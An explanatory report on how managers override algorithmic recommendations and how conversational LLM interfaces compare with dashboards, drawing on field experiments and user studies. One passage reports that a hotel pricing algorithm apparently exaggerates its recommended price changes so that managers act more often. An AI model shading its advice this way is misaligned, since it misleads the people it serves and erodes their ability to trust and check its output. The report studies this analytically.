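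Zhao and colleagues found that workers with a limit on overrides chose better products to override. Suppose a worker doubts ten of the recommendations for a machine. Two each have an 80% chance of being wrong, and the other eight each have a 40% chance. On average, overriding all ten would replace 4.8 wrong recommendations and 5.2 right ones, while overriding only the two most likely to be wrong would replace 1.6 wrong ones and 0.4 right ones. A worker who can make only two changes has a reason to identify those two.

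The gains were largest for experienced workers and, as at the car-parts retailer, for products in their growth stage. The limit applied only to reductions, so the experiment does not show whether limiting increases would work as well.

Studies of store managers show that it is hard to tell a good override from a bad one by looking at the order alone. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), another field experiment, describes managers who put off orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. It attributes these overrides to likely bias. But in a 2010 study of a supermarket chain, Karel van Donselaar and colleagues found that managers moved orders from busy days to quieter ones, and concluded that they were accounting for the work of handling goods, which the ordering system ignored. A postponed order could therefore reflect either bias or handling work.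 If the reason is handling work, the company can add its cost to the system so that managers don't need to override it.

### Hiring against a test's advice

Overrides also did badly in one of the largest studies of managers' discretion. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) examined 15 companies that filled low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but let their human-resources managers hire whom they liked. The companies wanted workers who would stay, because they paid for several weeks of training and half of all workers left within about 99 days. Workers hired using the test stayed about 25% longer.

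The researchers then looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool went without a job. They counted every such pair of applicants and calculated

exception rate = number of such pairs ÷ largest number possible in that pool

Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow applicant got a job ahead of seven greens, which makes seven pairs. Hiring four yellows would have made 4 × 10, or 40 pairs, so the exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5%. The average in the study was 22%.

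A high exception rate alone does not show that a manager chose badly, because both private information and bias lead to exceptions. But if managers made exceptions only when they knew more than the test, those who made more of them should have hired better people. Hoffman and colleagues found the opposite among 445 managers. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time.

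They also compared applicants from the same pool. Greens whom a manager passed over at first and hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The gap between passed-over greens and yellows was only about 4%, too small to be sure of. Managers didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work, since there was no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers at the companies that measured output per hour.

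Managers chose how many exceptions to make, so some other difference between them could explain part of the result. The data also leave out job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer, a manager who then hired a yellow applicant would appear to have ignored the test. However, the pattern held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this was less likely.

The nature of the jobs may explain more. Each worker did a single simple task alone. Managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled or complex work.

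Skill at overriding also varies from person to person. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decided on bail with the help of an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% are a reason not to apply the same override rule to everyone. A company that records its managers' overrides could give more freedom to those whose changes have helped.

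### Adjusted sales forecasts

Sales forecasting is a good area in which to keep records of overrides, because companies can later check both the system's figure and the manager's against actual sales, unless the product was out of stock. Even so, companies can go for years without making the comparison. Fildes and Goodwin (2020), in *Stability and innovation in the use of forecasting systems*, followed a pharmaceutical company over fifteen years. Its managers believed they made extensive use of a statistical forecasting system, but they overrode most of its forecasts. These overrides took considerable effort and often only made the forecasts less accurate. The company did not overhaul the process until ten years after the first observations.

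In a 2009 study of four companies, Fildes, Goodwin and two colleagues found that large adjustments to forecasts tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments helped less often than downward ones, which suggests that the forecasters were too optimistic.

Large and small adjustments probably have different causes. A manager who raises the system's sales forecast from 1,000 units to 1,600 usually has a definite reason, such as a promotion that the system has no record of. A manager who raises it to 1,030 may only have noticed that the last few weeks looked slightly better. Fildes and Goodwin cite evidence that people tend to see patterns and causes in random variation. The smaller adjustment can also reduce the forecast's error by 30 units at most.

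Managers make some overrides for reasons other than accuracy. Forecasters may bias a figure to gain an advantage within the organisation, for instance by forecasting low sales so that the department can beat the target, and a better system would not remove that motive.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

People also override systems because they have seen them fail. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions with the true results, some saw how their own predictions turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would decide a bonus of up to $10.

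Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human predictions. The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They compare this to driving, where people readily forgive themselves for picking a slow route, but many become reluctant to follow a satnav that does the same.

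It makes sense to trust a system less after it makes an error, but it is a mistake to compare it with a perfect forecast when the alternative is a person who errs more. An older explanation, which Dietvorst and colleagues trace to the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, is that people think algorithms are bound to err but that humans could in principle get everything right.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached an apparently contrary conclusion, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Their participants typically made a numerical estimate, received advice from either an algorithm or other people, and could then revise their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm.

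The two findings are compatible because the situations differed. Logg and colleagues did not show participants the algorithm's errors beforehand. In the 2015 experiments, too, most participants chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance. Logg's participants could also combine the advice with their own view, while Dietvorst's had to choose either the model or their own judgment for all ten predictions. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other people did, and were less accurate as a result.

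Whether people prefer a computer's advice also depends on the subject. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred their friends' recommendations to a computer's for books, films and jokes. A manager who sees a system's mistakes every week and considers the decision a matter of expertise is closer to Dietvorst's participants than to most of Logg's.

### Permission to make small changes

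If people dislike having to choose between the system's judgment and their own, letting them adjust its output might help. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict school pupils' results in a mathematics test on a scale from 0 to 100, and told them that a statistical model was wrong by 17.5 points on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points.

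A second experiment with 816 people varied the limit on how much they could change the model's forecasts. Of those who could change nothing, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% with a limit of 10 points, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. A change of 2 points gives people very little control over a forecast that is typically wrong by 17.5 points, but it was enough for most of them to choose the model.

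In a third experiment, participants made ten predictions using an assigned method, learned how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. The table shows the average errors in this second round.

| Method in the second round | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model by up to 10 points | 17.90 |
| Using the model unchanged | 18.20 |
| Adjusting the model freely | 20.25 |
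| Ignoring the model | 24.50 |

People chose these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers randomly decided whether each person was offered limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment also made smaller errors.

Limited adjustment was about as accurate as the model alone, and the difference between 17.90 and 18.20 could easily be chance. In the first round, people who adjusted freely did worse than the unchanged model. Being able to adjust the predictions therefore helped by making people more willing to use the model, but the adjustments did little to improve accuracy. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports a similar trade-off from another experiment, in which human involvement increased the adoption of automated decisions but reduced their accuracy.

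The experiment gives companies a reason for caution about requiring staff to follow a model. People who had to use the model unchanged were less satisfied, and only 12% chose to continue that way, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust it. The task also gave participants no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues note that where forecasters do have such information, large adjustments may improve accuracy and a tight limit may not.

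### Recommendations for managers who rarely act

A system's designers can also anticipate how managers will respond and change its advice accordingly. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2022) found signs of this in about 14 months of room prices from nine hotels. An outside company's algorithm recommended a price for each room and arrival date. Managers could accept a recommendation with one click, but to set a different price they had to open other screens and type it in.

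Recommendations changed about once a week, but managers changed a price only about once every 35 days, so most of the time they left an old price in place. When they did change a price, they copied the recommendation in about 85% of cases. That figure overstates how closely they followed the system because it counts only the prices they changed. The share they copied rose to 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, even though a mistake in a large change costs more.

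Managers who typed in their own price, by contrast, changed it by about 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation, as if they thought the recommended changes were too large. Garcia and colleagues argue that they probably were. The company behind the algorithm advertises the extra revenue it earns for hotels, and its software can update a price without effort. Managers have to spend time on each update, so they make fewer than the company would like, and a bigger recommended change is more likely to get them to act.

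In the researchers' model, the lost profit grows with the square of the distance between the actual price and the best one. Suppose the best price is 10% above the current one, so that doing nothing loses 10², or 100 units of profit. If a recommendation of 10% persuades managers to act 40% of the time, the average loss is 60. If a recommendation of 12% persuades them 60% of the time, those who copy it overshoot by 2% and lose only 4 units, and the average loss is

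0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 4 = 42.4

The exaggeration therefore benefits the hotel in this example, but exaggerating more would not help. If a recommendation of 15% persuaded managers to act 70% of the time, the average loss would be 47.5, which is lower than the 60 under the honest recommendation but higher than the loss at 12%.

Garcia and colleagues estimated that the recommendations exaggerated price changes by a factor of about 1.2, so a 10% change would be recommended as 12%. They also calculated that letting the algorithm set every price would reduce the losses from wrong prices by 8% to 35%. About four fifths of that gain would come from changing prices more often, and a tenth from removing the exaggeration.

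The researchers estimated these figures with an economic model and had no access to the algorithm itself. Cautious managers might also have moved prices by less than recommended even if the recommendations were not exaggerated. If the estimate is correct, though, managers are right to learn to discount the advice, and a new manager who takes it literally will change prices too much.

### Rules for overriding

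A company that wants some overrides but not others can build a rule into the interface. The table compares five such rules for a shop whose system recommends ordering 300 units.

| Rule | What the manager can do | What it guards against | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on size | Order between 270 and 330 units | Large mistakes | Blocks a large correction for a promotion |
| Limit on number | Change any two orders in each delivery | Frequent tinkering | Blocks a third justified change in an unusual week |
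| Required reason | Order any quantity after giving a reason | Casual changes | Takes time even when the change is right |
| Review of exceptions | Approve or change only orders outside a normal range | Wasted checking | Lets through a wrong order of normal size |
| Combination by formula | Enter a forecast, which the software averages with its own | Reliance on one judgement alone | Dilutes knowledge that should settle the matter |

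Limiting the size of adjustments has the best evidence for getting people to accept the system, but it suits decisions where managers know little that the system does not. When managers do have private knowledge, this limit blocks the large adjustments that tended to help in the four companies and allows the small ones that often did harm. Limiting the number of adjustments allows large ones and discourages small ones, since managers will probably save their changes for cases that matter. The vending-machine experiment supports limiting the number, though so far only for restocking.

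Requiring a reason adds a little effort to each override, and the hotel managers show how much that can matter. It would discourage the change from 1,000 to 1,030, but it might also discourage a justified correction on a busy afternoon. The main benefit may be that the company can later check whether overrides marked "promotion" improved the forecast more than those marked "sales looked low". That record would be useless if a manager always picked the first reason on the list.

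Some pricing companies already have people review only exceptions. Their algorithms change prices automatically within a set range and ask for human approval outside it, according to Garcia and colleagues. This draws attention to unusual prices, but failing to change a price can be just as costly. If a festival comes to town and the algorithm leaves a room at €100 when guests would pay €180, the system doesn't flag the price for review. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe a different arrangement at the online retailer Zalando, where managers monitor the prices that algorithms set for most products and can override them. Managers monitoring prices this way could catch the missing increase if they looked at that room's price.

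Combining the two judgements by formula does not require anyone to decide who is right. If the system gets a weight of w, then

combined forecast = w × system's forecast + (1 − w) × manager's forecast

A manager who is less accurate than the system can still improve its forecast by making different mistakes. Suppose neither forecast is biased, the system's typical error (its standard deviation) is 10 units and the manager's is 15. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average of the two forecasts gives the system a weight of 15² ÷ (10² + 15²), or about 0.69, and has a typical error of 8.3. The benefit shrinks as the two sets of errors become more alike. In this example it disappears when their correlation reaches two thirds, where the best weight for the manager is zero.

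Averaging a manager's forecast with the system's improves it little when the two are nearly the same, so the manager has to enter a forecast before seeing the system's figure. In the first experiment on adjustable forecasts, people who saw the model's prediction and could use it freely ended up 8.2 points away from it on average, compared with 18.7 points for people who made their predictions without seeing it.

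Managers may also learn to work around the formula. Suppose it gives their forecast a weight of 30%, the system forecasts 100 units, and a manager is sure the right figure is 130. Entering 130 would produce a combined forecast of 109, so the manager has to enter 200 to get 130. Garcia and colleagues attribute the same kind of exaggeration to the hotel algorithm, and it would leave the company without a record of what managers really expected, which it needs to set the weights.

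## What changes when a manager asks in plain language instead of reading a dashboard?

Many decisions start with a question, such as which region is behind its target, before there is any recommendation to override. A manager using a dashboard looks for the answer by choosing views and filters, while one using a conversational interface types or speaks the question in ordinary language and gets a written answer. Researchers have built such conversational interfaces since about 1970, and the early ones show why plain language is harder to use than it looks.

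### Early systems and their hidden limits

LUNAR, which William Woods and his colleagues built in the early 1970s, let geologists ask in English about the chemistry of the rocks that Apollo 11 had brought back from the Moon. By its builders' count, it handled 78% of 111 requests at a demonstration in 1971. LADDER, which SRI International developed later in the decade, answered questions about US Navy ships. It could process fragments, so a user who had asked for the length of one ship could type just the name of another to get its length. INTELLECT, a commercial product of the early 1980s, let users query business databases in English.

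Each program could process only the English covered by the grammar and dictionary its builders had prepared, and nothing on the screen showed users what that included. A menu lists its options and a command language has a manual, but an empty text box seems to accept anything. Suppose a question contains three phrases, each with three natural wordings, and the program recognises only one wording of each. Only one of the 27 possible sentences will work. A user whose sentence fails cannot tell which phrase caused the problem or whether the database lacks the information, and can only guess at another wording.

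INTELLECT, a natural-language query system, reduced users' guesswork by restating each request in stiff, command-like English. Ben Shneiderman, who had coined the term "direct manipulation", observed that users began to imitate this style because they expected it to work. They were therefore learning a command language from the system's examples.

According to *Using Restricted Natural Language for Data Retrieval* (Turner, Jarke and colleagues, 1982), companies faced a growing backlog of requests for new software, and one proposed remedy was to let casual users query databases themselves. Specialists disagreed about whether those users needed a language close to English or a formal one.

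Jarke, Turner and colleagues compared SQL, the formal language that is still the standard way to query databases, with NLS, a restricted form of English with about 800 grammar rules (*A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval*, 1983; journal version 1985). They tested both on real work at New York University's business school, which held records on more than 20,000 graduates and their donations.

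The researchers had expected deans and fundraising staff to use the system themselves, but they had neither the time nor the patience. Instead, eight paid intermediaries took their requests and ran the queries, much as "chauffeurs" did in companies. Half of the intermediaries started with the natural language system and half with SQL, and they swapped after about six weeks. Together they typed 1,081 queries for 87 tasks, or about 12 per task.

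SQL did better on a variety of measures, but the natural language system took less effort to use. Users of both did much worse than laboratory studies had suggested, which Jarke and colleagues attributed to the complexity of real work and to generous marking in laboratories. In an earlier paper-and-pencil test, performance did not differ significantly between the two languages (Vassiliou, Jarke and colleagues, *Natural Language for Database Queries*, 1983).

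NLS users also could not always phrase requests in ordinary English. To find graduates whose surnames began with S, a user had to ask for those "whose last name is like S%", a notation borrowed from SQL. The training covered the language's restrictions, ways around them and features that did not yet work. Jarke and colleagues pointed out that such restrictions might be harder to learn than a formal syntax, because they conflict with the English people already know.

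### From a request to an answer

Large language models have removed most of the vocabulary problem. A manager can write "graduates", "alumni" or "people who studied here" and get an answer. But the system may still answer a different question from the one the manager meant. Current systems typically work in five steps.

1. The manager types a request. The system passes it to the language model, along with a description of the available data and any earlier messages.
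2. The model interprets the request by matching its words to the data. It might match "margin" to a particular column and "last quarter" to a pair of dates.
3. The model writes a query, chooses a ready-made function or changes an input to a planning model. Ordinary software then runs it.
4. The database or planning model returns a result, usually a few numbers or a table.
5. The language model turns the result into a written answer.

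Systems differ most in how they get the data to answer a manager's question. The chatbot that Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* could call only a fixed set of functions that read machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. SQL-LLM, the system in Ipeirotis and Zheng's *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), writes a new SQL query for each request. Fixed functions limit both what managers can ask and what can go wrong. A system that writes its own queries can answer almost any question about the data, but it can also answer a different question from the one the manager asked.

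Ordinary software does the calculation, so the numbers are usually right for the query that ran. But if that query doesn't match what the manager asked, the manager gets the answer to a different question.

### One question with eight meanings

Suppose a manager at a company with two regions asks in May, "Which region missed its margin target last quarter?" Three terms in the question each have two reasonable meanings.

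- Margin can mean gross margin, which is what remains of sales after the cost of the goods, or operating margin, which also deducts costs such as rent and wages.
- The target can be the one in the original budget or the one the company revised in February.
- The last quarter can be January to March, or February to April if the company's financial year starts in February.

That makes 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, meanings. The table gives invented figures for all of them.

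| Margin and period | North | South | Original target | Region that missed it | Revised target | Region that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, January–March | 39.5% | 40.5% | 40% | North | 39% | None |
| Gross, February–April | 40.5% | 38.5% | 40% | South | 39% | South |
| Operating, January–March | 13.0% | 11.5% | 12% | South | 11% | None |
| Operating, February–April | 13.0% | 10.5% | 12% | South | 11% | South |

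Under five of the meanings the answer is South, under one it is North, and under two it is neither. "North missed its margin target last quarter" is a clear sentence and is true under one meaning. A manager who meant operating margin would have no reason to doubt it and might ask the wrong regional head for an explanation.

If the model picks the intended reading of each term nine times in ten, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time. Most wrong readings still lead to the right name, South. That spares the manager a mistake this time but also makes the system look more dependable than it is.

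A dashboard shows everyone the same figure and can label it with its definition, though managers can misunderstand that definition as easily as one used in a conversation. When managers ask in plain language, the model may choose a definition anew each time, so two managers who word the same question differently could come to a meeting blaming different regions for the same problem.

The system can ask which meaning the manager intends. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe earlier research systems that asked, for instance, whether "sales" meant the amount sold or the number of sales. This works for simple ambiguities, but repetitive questions frustrate users. Asking about all three terms would probably annoy a manager who wanted a quick answer.

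The system could instead include its assumptions in the answer: "North missed the original target for gross margin in January–March, with 39.5% against 40%." This takes one line and lets the manager object to any of them. A company can also settle the definitions beforehand, so that "margin" always means gross margin unless the manager specifies otherwise. This makes answers consistent but returns the choice to whoever maintains the definitions. A better language model would only partly help, because it cannot infer which target the manager means if the company regularly uses both.

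### A chatbot and a dashboard compared

Figliè and colleagues, at the University of Pisa and Brunel University, ran one of the most direct comparisons of the two interfaces among working managers. They recruited people online who worked in manufacturing or related industries and made decisions about production, supply or strategy. Of the 313 who started, 134 remained after eligibility and quality checks, most of them middle managers. Sixty-four used a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 70 used a dashboard with filters and charts. The assignment procedure balanced the groups for data literacy (self-rated skill with data) and familiarity with each kind of interface.

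Both groups had the same year of simulated factory data. They did three increasingly difficult tasks. The first was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required combining more figures before making a decision. After each task, participants rated their workload on a standard questionnaire whose items include mental demand, effort and frustration.

| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard | Extra workload with the dashboard |
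|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.933 | 0.857 | 81 s | 118 s | 1.74 |
| Middle | 0.866 | 0.827 | 209 s | 181 s | 0.91 |
| Hardest | 0.470 | 0.502 | 380 s | 339 s | 0.78 |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer matched the researchers' scoring rules. The last column uses the statistical model's own scale, so its values are meaningful only when compared between rows.

The chatbot reduced reported workload on all three tasks, but its advantage on the hardest task was less than half as large as on the easiest. The estimated advantage on the hardest task was still reliably above zero, although the paper's discussion describes it as having disappeared.

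Average accuracy was 0.756 with the chatbot and 0.730 with the dashboard, a difference that could be due to chance. The dashboard's small lead on the hardest task could also be due to chance. On the easiest task, the main analysis found a reliable advantage for the chatbot, but a supplementary analysis did not. There is stronger evidence that the chatbot's accuracy relative to the dashboard's fell by about 11 percentage points from the easiest task to the hardest.

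Time followed a similar pattern. People finished the easiest task about 37 seconds faster with the chatbot. They were slower with it on the other two, but those differences could be due to chance.

This pattern probably arises because a chatbot spares people the search for a figure but gives them less help in comparing figures. A manager who asks about five machines in turn has to scroll back or remember the earlier answers, while a dashboard can show all five at once. This explanation agrees with the theory of cognitive fit and with a 2003 experiment by Cheri Speier and Michael Morris. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that people in that experiment were more accurate with text queries on simple tasks and with a visual interface on complex ones.

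Because the tasks came in a fixed order, the gap might have narrowed through practice even if the tasks had been equally hard. By the third task, dashboard users had had time to learn where everything was. A company choosing between a dashboard and a chatbot would need to know whether practice or difficulty explains the result. Managers who open the same dashboard every morning would still save time on simple questions with a chatbot if the cause is difficulty, but they have little to gain even on those questions if it is practice.

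The experiment may also have made asking a question easier than it is at work. Participants had the task in writing, and 29 of the 64 chatbot users pasted at least part of it into the chat. These users finished about 59 seconds faster on average than those who didn't, but they were no more accurate. A manager with a vague worry about rising costs has no text to paste and must first work out what to ask.

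Figliè and colleagues expected the dashboard to hinder people with low data literacy more than others, but the planned comparison did not confirm this. In a further analysis, people in the lowest-literacy group were about 12 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than with the dashboard. This result is worth testing again but is weak evidence by itself.

### Willingness to rely on the answer

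Participants also rated how likely they were to act on the information under three conditions. Chatbot and dashboard users did not differ reliably when the information came from their assigned interface alone, or when a colleague had given a second opinion. Chatbot users were more willing to act after checking the information with another analytical tool.

A lower workload did not make people more willing to rely on the chatbot alone. However, the questions measured stated intentions and were not a validated scale. A manager who says that checking matters may still skip it on a busy day. The experiment was also not designed to isolate how a conversational style affects trust.

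The study was also limited by its use of a simulated factory, where managers faced no consequences for choosing badly. The two harder tasks may have had other reasonable answers that lost points under the scoring rules. One of the researchers holds a senior position at Zerynth, whose industrial analytics platform inspired parts of the dashboard. The study used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes on the hardest task, but they would not necessarily help people compare figures that arrive one message at a time.

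### How people check a chatbot's answer

Before this experiment, Figliè and colleagues watched 20 people use both kinds of interface and then interviewed them. Eighteen of them had studied computer science and most were students, so they probably knew more than the average manager about how chatbots fail.

They generally found the chatbot more useful. One described it as "one shot", meaning that they could ask a single question and get an answer without finding the right view or holding numbers in mind. The table shows which interface they said they would choose in different circumstances.

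| What matters most | Chatbot | Dashboard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| A direct answer | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Analysis | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Confidence in the result | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Several participants said seeing the underlying values made them more confident. They tended to blame their own inexperience when they doubted the dashboard, but more often blamed the system when they doubted the chatbot.

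Some users checked the chatbot by repeating a question. This can expose an inconsistent answer, but it is poor at catching an error that the chatbot repeats. A model that always interprets "margin" as gross margin will name North every time, even if the manager meant a different margin. Others challenged an answer to see whether it changed. If it does, the manager knows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which.

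A third approach was to ask the chatbot about its method. One participant wanted to know whether it had retrieved documents before answering, and would believe it only if it had. This is a sensible question, but the reply is also generated text and may not match what the software did. An independent record, such as the query that ran, is better evidence.

Checking a dashboard by eye has its own problems. Participants in this small study lost their place, reopened the same views to compare machines and sometimes took notes by hand. One zoomed in on a machine and could not find the way back. The extra effort did not guarantee better accuracy. The only clear difference was on one of the four tasks, where answers were more accurate with the chatbot.

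Another participant thought a dashboard was better when people did not yet know what to ask. The managers at Westinghouse had found unexpected problems while browsing their sales and stock figures, and a chatbot that only answers questions offers fewer chances for that. For example, a manager who asks only about North's margin would not learn from the answer that South's returns have doubled.

### When users can read the query

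People who know SQL can check a chatbot's interpretation directly if the screen shows the query. For the margin question, it might be:

```
SELECT region
FROM results
WHERE quarter = '2026 Q1'
  AND gross_margin < budget_margin;
```

Even a manager who has never written SQL can see that the system chose gross margin and the budget target. The third choice is still hidden, because "2026 Q1" could refer to the calendar year or the financial year, and the manager can't tell which without knowing how the company filled in that column.

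To test what happens when trained users can see the query, Ipeirotis and Zheng recruited 20 data analysts, business-intelligence professionals and graduate students who all knew at least basic SQL. Ten used SQL-LLM, which showed the generated query in an editable pane and ran it only when the user pressed a button. The other ten wrote their own SQL in Snowflake, a commercial database platform. All 20 answered the same 12 questions about books, geography and American legislators.

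SQL-LLM users took about 31% less time per question than people who wrote the SQL themselves, but they answered 46% correctly, compared with 64%. With so few participants, the accuracy gap could be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a 39-point loss to a 2-point gain. One SQL-LLM user's system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, but excluding that person raises the group's accuracy only to 50%.

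The first version of the paper reported the opposite, that accuracy rose from 50% to 75% with SQL-LLM. Ipeirotis and Zheng later rebuilt the analysis from the raw records because earlier versions had relied partly on values assistants recorded by hand. The revised result deserves more weight because they ran each submitted query and compared its output with that of a reference query they had checked.

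The two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with SQL-LLM and 4.2 without it, but this measure leaves out the harm errors can do. In both groups, the most common kind of wrong query ran normally and returned a believable result. The study's totals work out to about 2.4 of these errors per hour with SQL-LLM and 1.2 without it. A manager who acts on every answer would therefore act on about twice as many undetected errors per hour with SQL-LLM, though the sample is so small that this ratio is very uncertain.

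One task was to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten SQL-LLM users submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted people like Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. The faulty condition was on the screen, and all four knew enough SQL to read it, but the wrong count looked as reasonable as the right one.

In usable recordings of 11 participants thinking aloud, those who wrote their own SQL usually explored the tables first. SQL-LLM suggested which tables to use, and two of its four recorded users did most of their checking after the query appeared. Checking afterwards may be harder to do well, because the user has not learned as much about the data.

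Satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy in both groups. Snowflake users were right on 65% of the questions where they said something positive and 67% of the others. Confusion was a better guide. SQL-LLM users were right on 31% of the questions where they voiced confusion and 67% of the others. A company could therefore make it easy for users to flag a confusing answer and send it to an analyst.

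Unlike most managers, these participants could read SQL and received a hint naming the relevant columns or conditions with every question. If the query is visible, a manager who can't read SQL can ask a colleague for help with it, but can check the answer alone only to a limited extent.

### Joining chat to a query, a chart or a model

Several designs try to make the query readable to people who don't know SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe DIY, which breaks a query into steps and shows the intermediate result of each, and QueryVis, which draws the query as a diagram. A newer system, SQLucid, explains each part of the query in plain language, highlights the matching part of the request and lets the user edit it. In user studies, people completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid and between 56% and 67% with earlier tools. Their confidence rose from 3.8 to 6.4 on a seven-point scale.

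Zheng Ning and colleagues got less encouraging results when they gave people generated queries to repair and compared several kinds of help, including dialogue, step-by-step explanation and diagrams. None significantly improved speed or accuracy over editing the SQL directly, often because users could not work out what the system had got wrong. SQLucid may have done better because it closely links each explanation to something the user can change, but no experiment has isolated this feature.

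Managers may find a chart easier to inspect than any form of query. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chatbot answer the first question and then open the matching view on a dashboard. The margin question could bring up a chart of both regions beside a line for the target, with three menus set to "gross margin", "original target" and "January–March". Changing the last menu to "February–April" would show the problem in South instead of North. The manager would see that the answer depends on the definition without having to think of the right follow-up question. This arrangement needs testing too, because switching between a conversation and a chart takes effort.

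The same approach can work with a planning model. In 2023, Microsoft researchers introduced OptiGuide, which lets planners ask about the results of optimisation software, which searches for the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of constraints. They applied it to decisions about where to place servers in Microsoft's data centres. The language model translates a planner's question into a small change to the program, the optimisation software rather than the language model works out the new plan, and the language model then describes the difference. The company can do this without sharing its data with the language model.

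Suppose two suppliers, A and B, can each deliver 100 units, and two warehouses, North and South, need 80 and 60. If the planner asks, "What if A can't deliver to North?", OptiGuide would add one constraint setting deliveries from A to North to zero and run the software again.

| Delivery | Cost per unit | Units in the original plan | Units in the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to North | $2 | 80 | 0 |
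| A to South | $5 | 0 | 40 |
| B to North | $4 | 0 | 80 |
| B to South | $3 | 60 | 20 |
| Total cost | | $340 | $580 |

In this example of what-if analysis in plain language, the cost rises by $240, because supplying North uses up most of B's capacity and forces South to buy from A at a higher price. A planner working from the price list might expect an increase of $160, or $2 for each of North's 80 units.

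The weak point is still how the software interprets the question. If the planner had asked about June only and the added constraint covered the whole year, the software would return the best plan for the wrong problem. Showing the constraint in words beside the answer, as "A to North: 0 units, all months", would let the planner catch the error without reading code. Microsoft's tests compared the generated code's results with known correct answers, which measures how often the translation works but not how often a planner notices when it fails.

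## Do managers trust a system too much when it converses with them?

A planner who fully trusts a conversational system has little reason to check which constraint it added to the model. That trust could have at least three causes.

- The dialogue form. Asking a question and getting a reply resembles consulting a colleague, whatever the reply contains.
- The wording. Fluent, detailed and confident sentences can make an answer seem well founded.
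- The quality of the answers. People may trust a system because it has usually been right.

Managers may trust a conversational system because its answers are good, because it uses dialogue, or because of how its answers are worded. Only the first is a good reason. To isolate one cause, an experiment has to change it and hold the other two constant. Researchers could test the effect of dialogue by recommending the same 300 units in a chat and on an ordinary form. To test the effect of wording, they could present the recommendation in one chat as "Order 300" and in another as "After a thorough analysis of your sales, 300 is clearly the best choice".

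Pedrazzoli, D'Asaro and Badino (2023), in *How do Decision Support Systems Nudge?*, compare a conversational system to a shop assistant, who can steer a customer with arguments, flattery or the wording of a question. They offer the comparison as an idea for research and report no experiment.

### The same advice in a chat and on a form

In *To Trust or Not To Trust*, Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2022) at Delft University of Technology came close to isolating the effect of dialogue. They recruited 240 people online and asked each to find housing for imaginary students. Each student had three or five requirements, such as a maximum rent, and only one house in the database met them all. Half the participants entered the requirements on a web form. The others used a text chat, where they could type freely or press suggested replies.

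The same program then recommended a house in both interfaces. For half of each group, it recommended the right house if the participant had entered the requirements correctly, and for the other half it always recommended a wrong one. Participants could accept the recommendation or open the full list of houses and choose for themselves. After each of two searches, they answered 26 questions, and the researchers averaged the answers into a trust score from 1 to 5.

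| | Chat, good advice | Chat, bad advice | Form, good advice | Form, bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 3.87 | 3.45 | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Opened the full list | 38% | 65% | 72% | 86% |
| Chose the right house | 65% | 42% | 63% | 53% |

People who got bad advice through a chat trusted the system more than people who got good advice through a form. The chat predated current language models and followed a prepared structure, so fluent generated text cannot explain the difference.

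When the advice was bad, chat users made 35% of their choices without opening the list, compared with 14% for form users. All of these choices were wrong, because every recommendation was wrong. When they did open the list, chat users found the right house about 65% of the time and form users 62%. Chat users therefore did as well as form users when they checked, but they checked less often. Overall, chat users' share of right choices was 11 percentage points lower, though a gap of that size could still be due to chance in samples this small.

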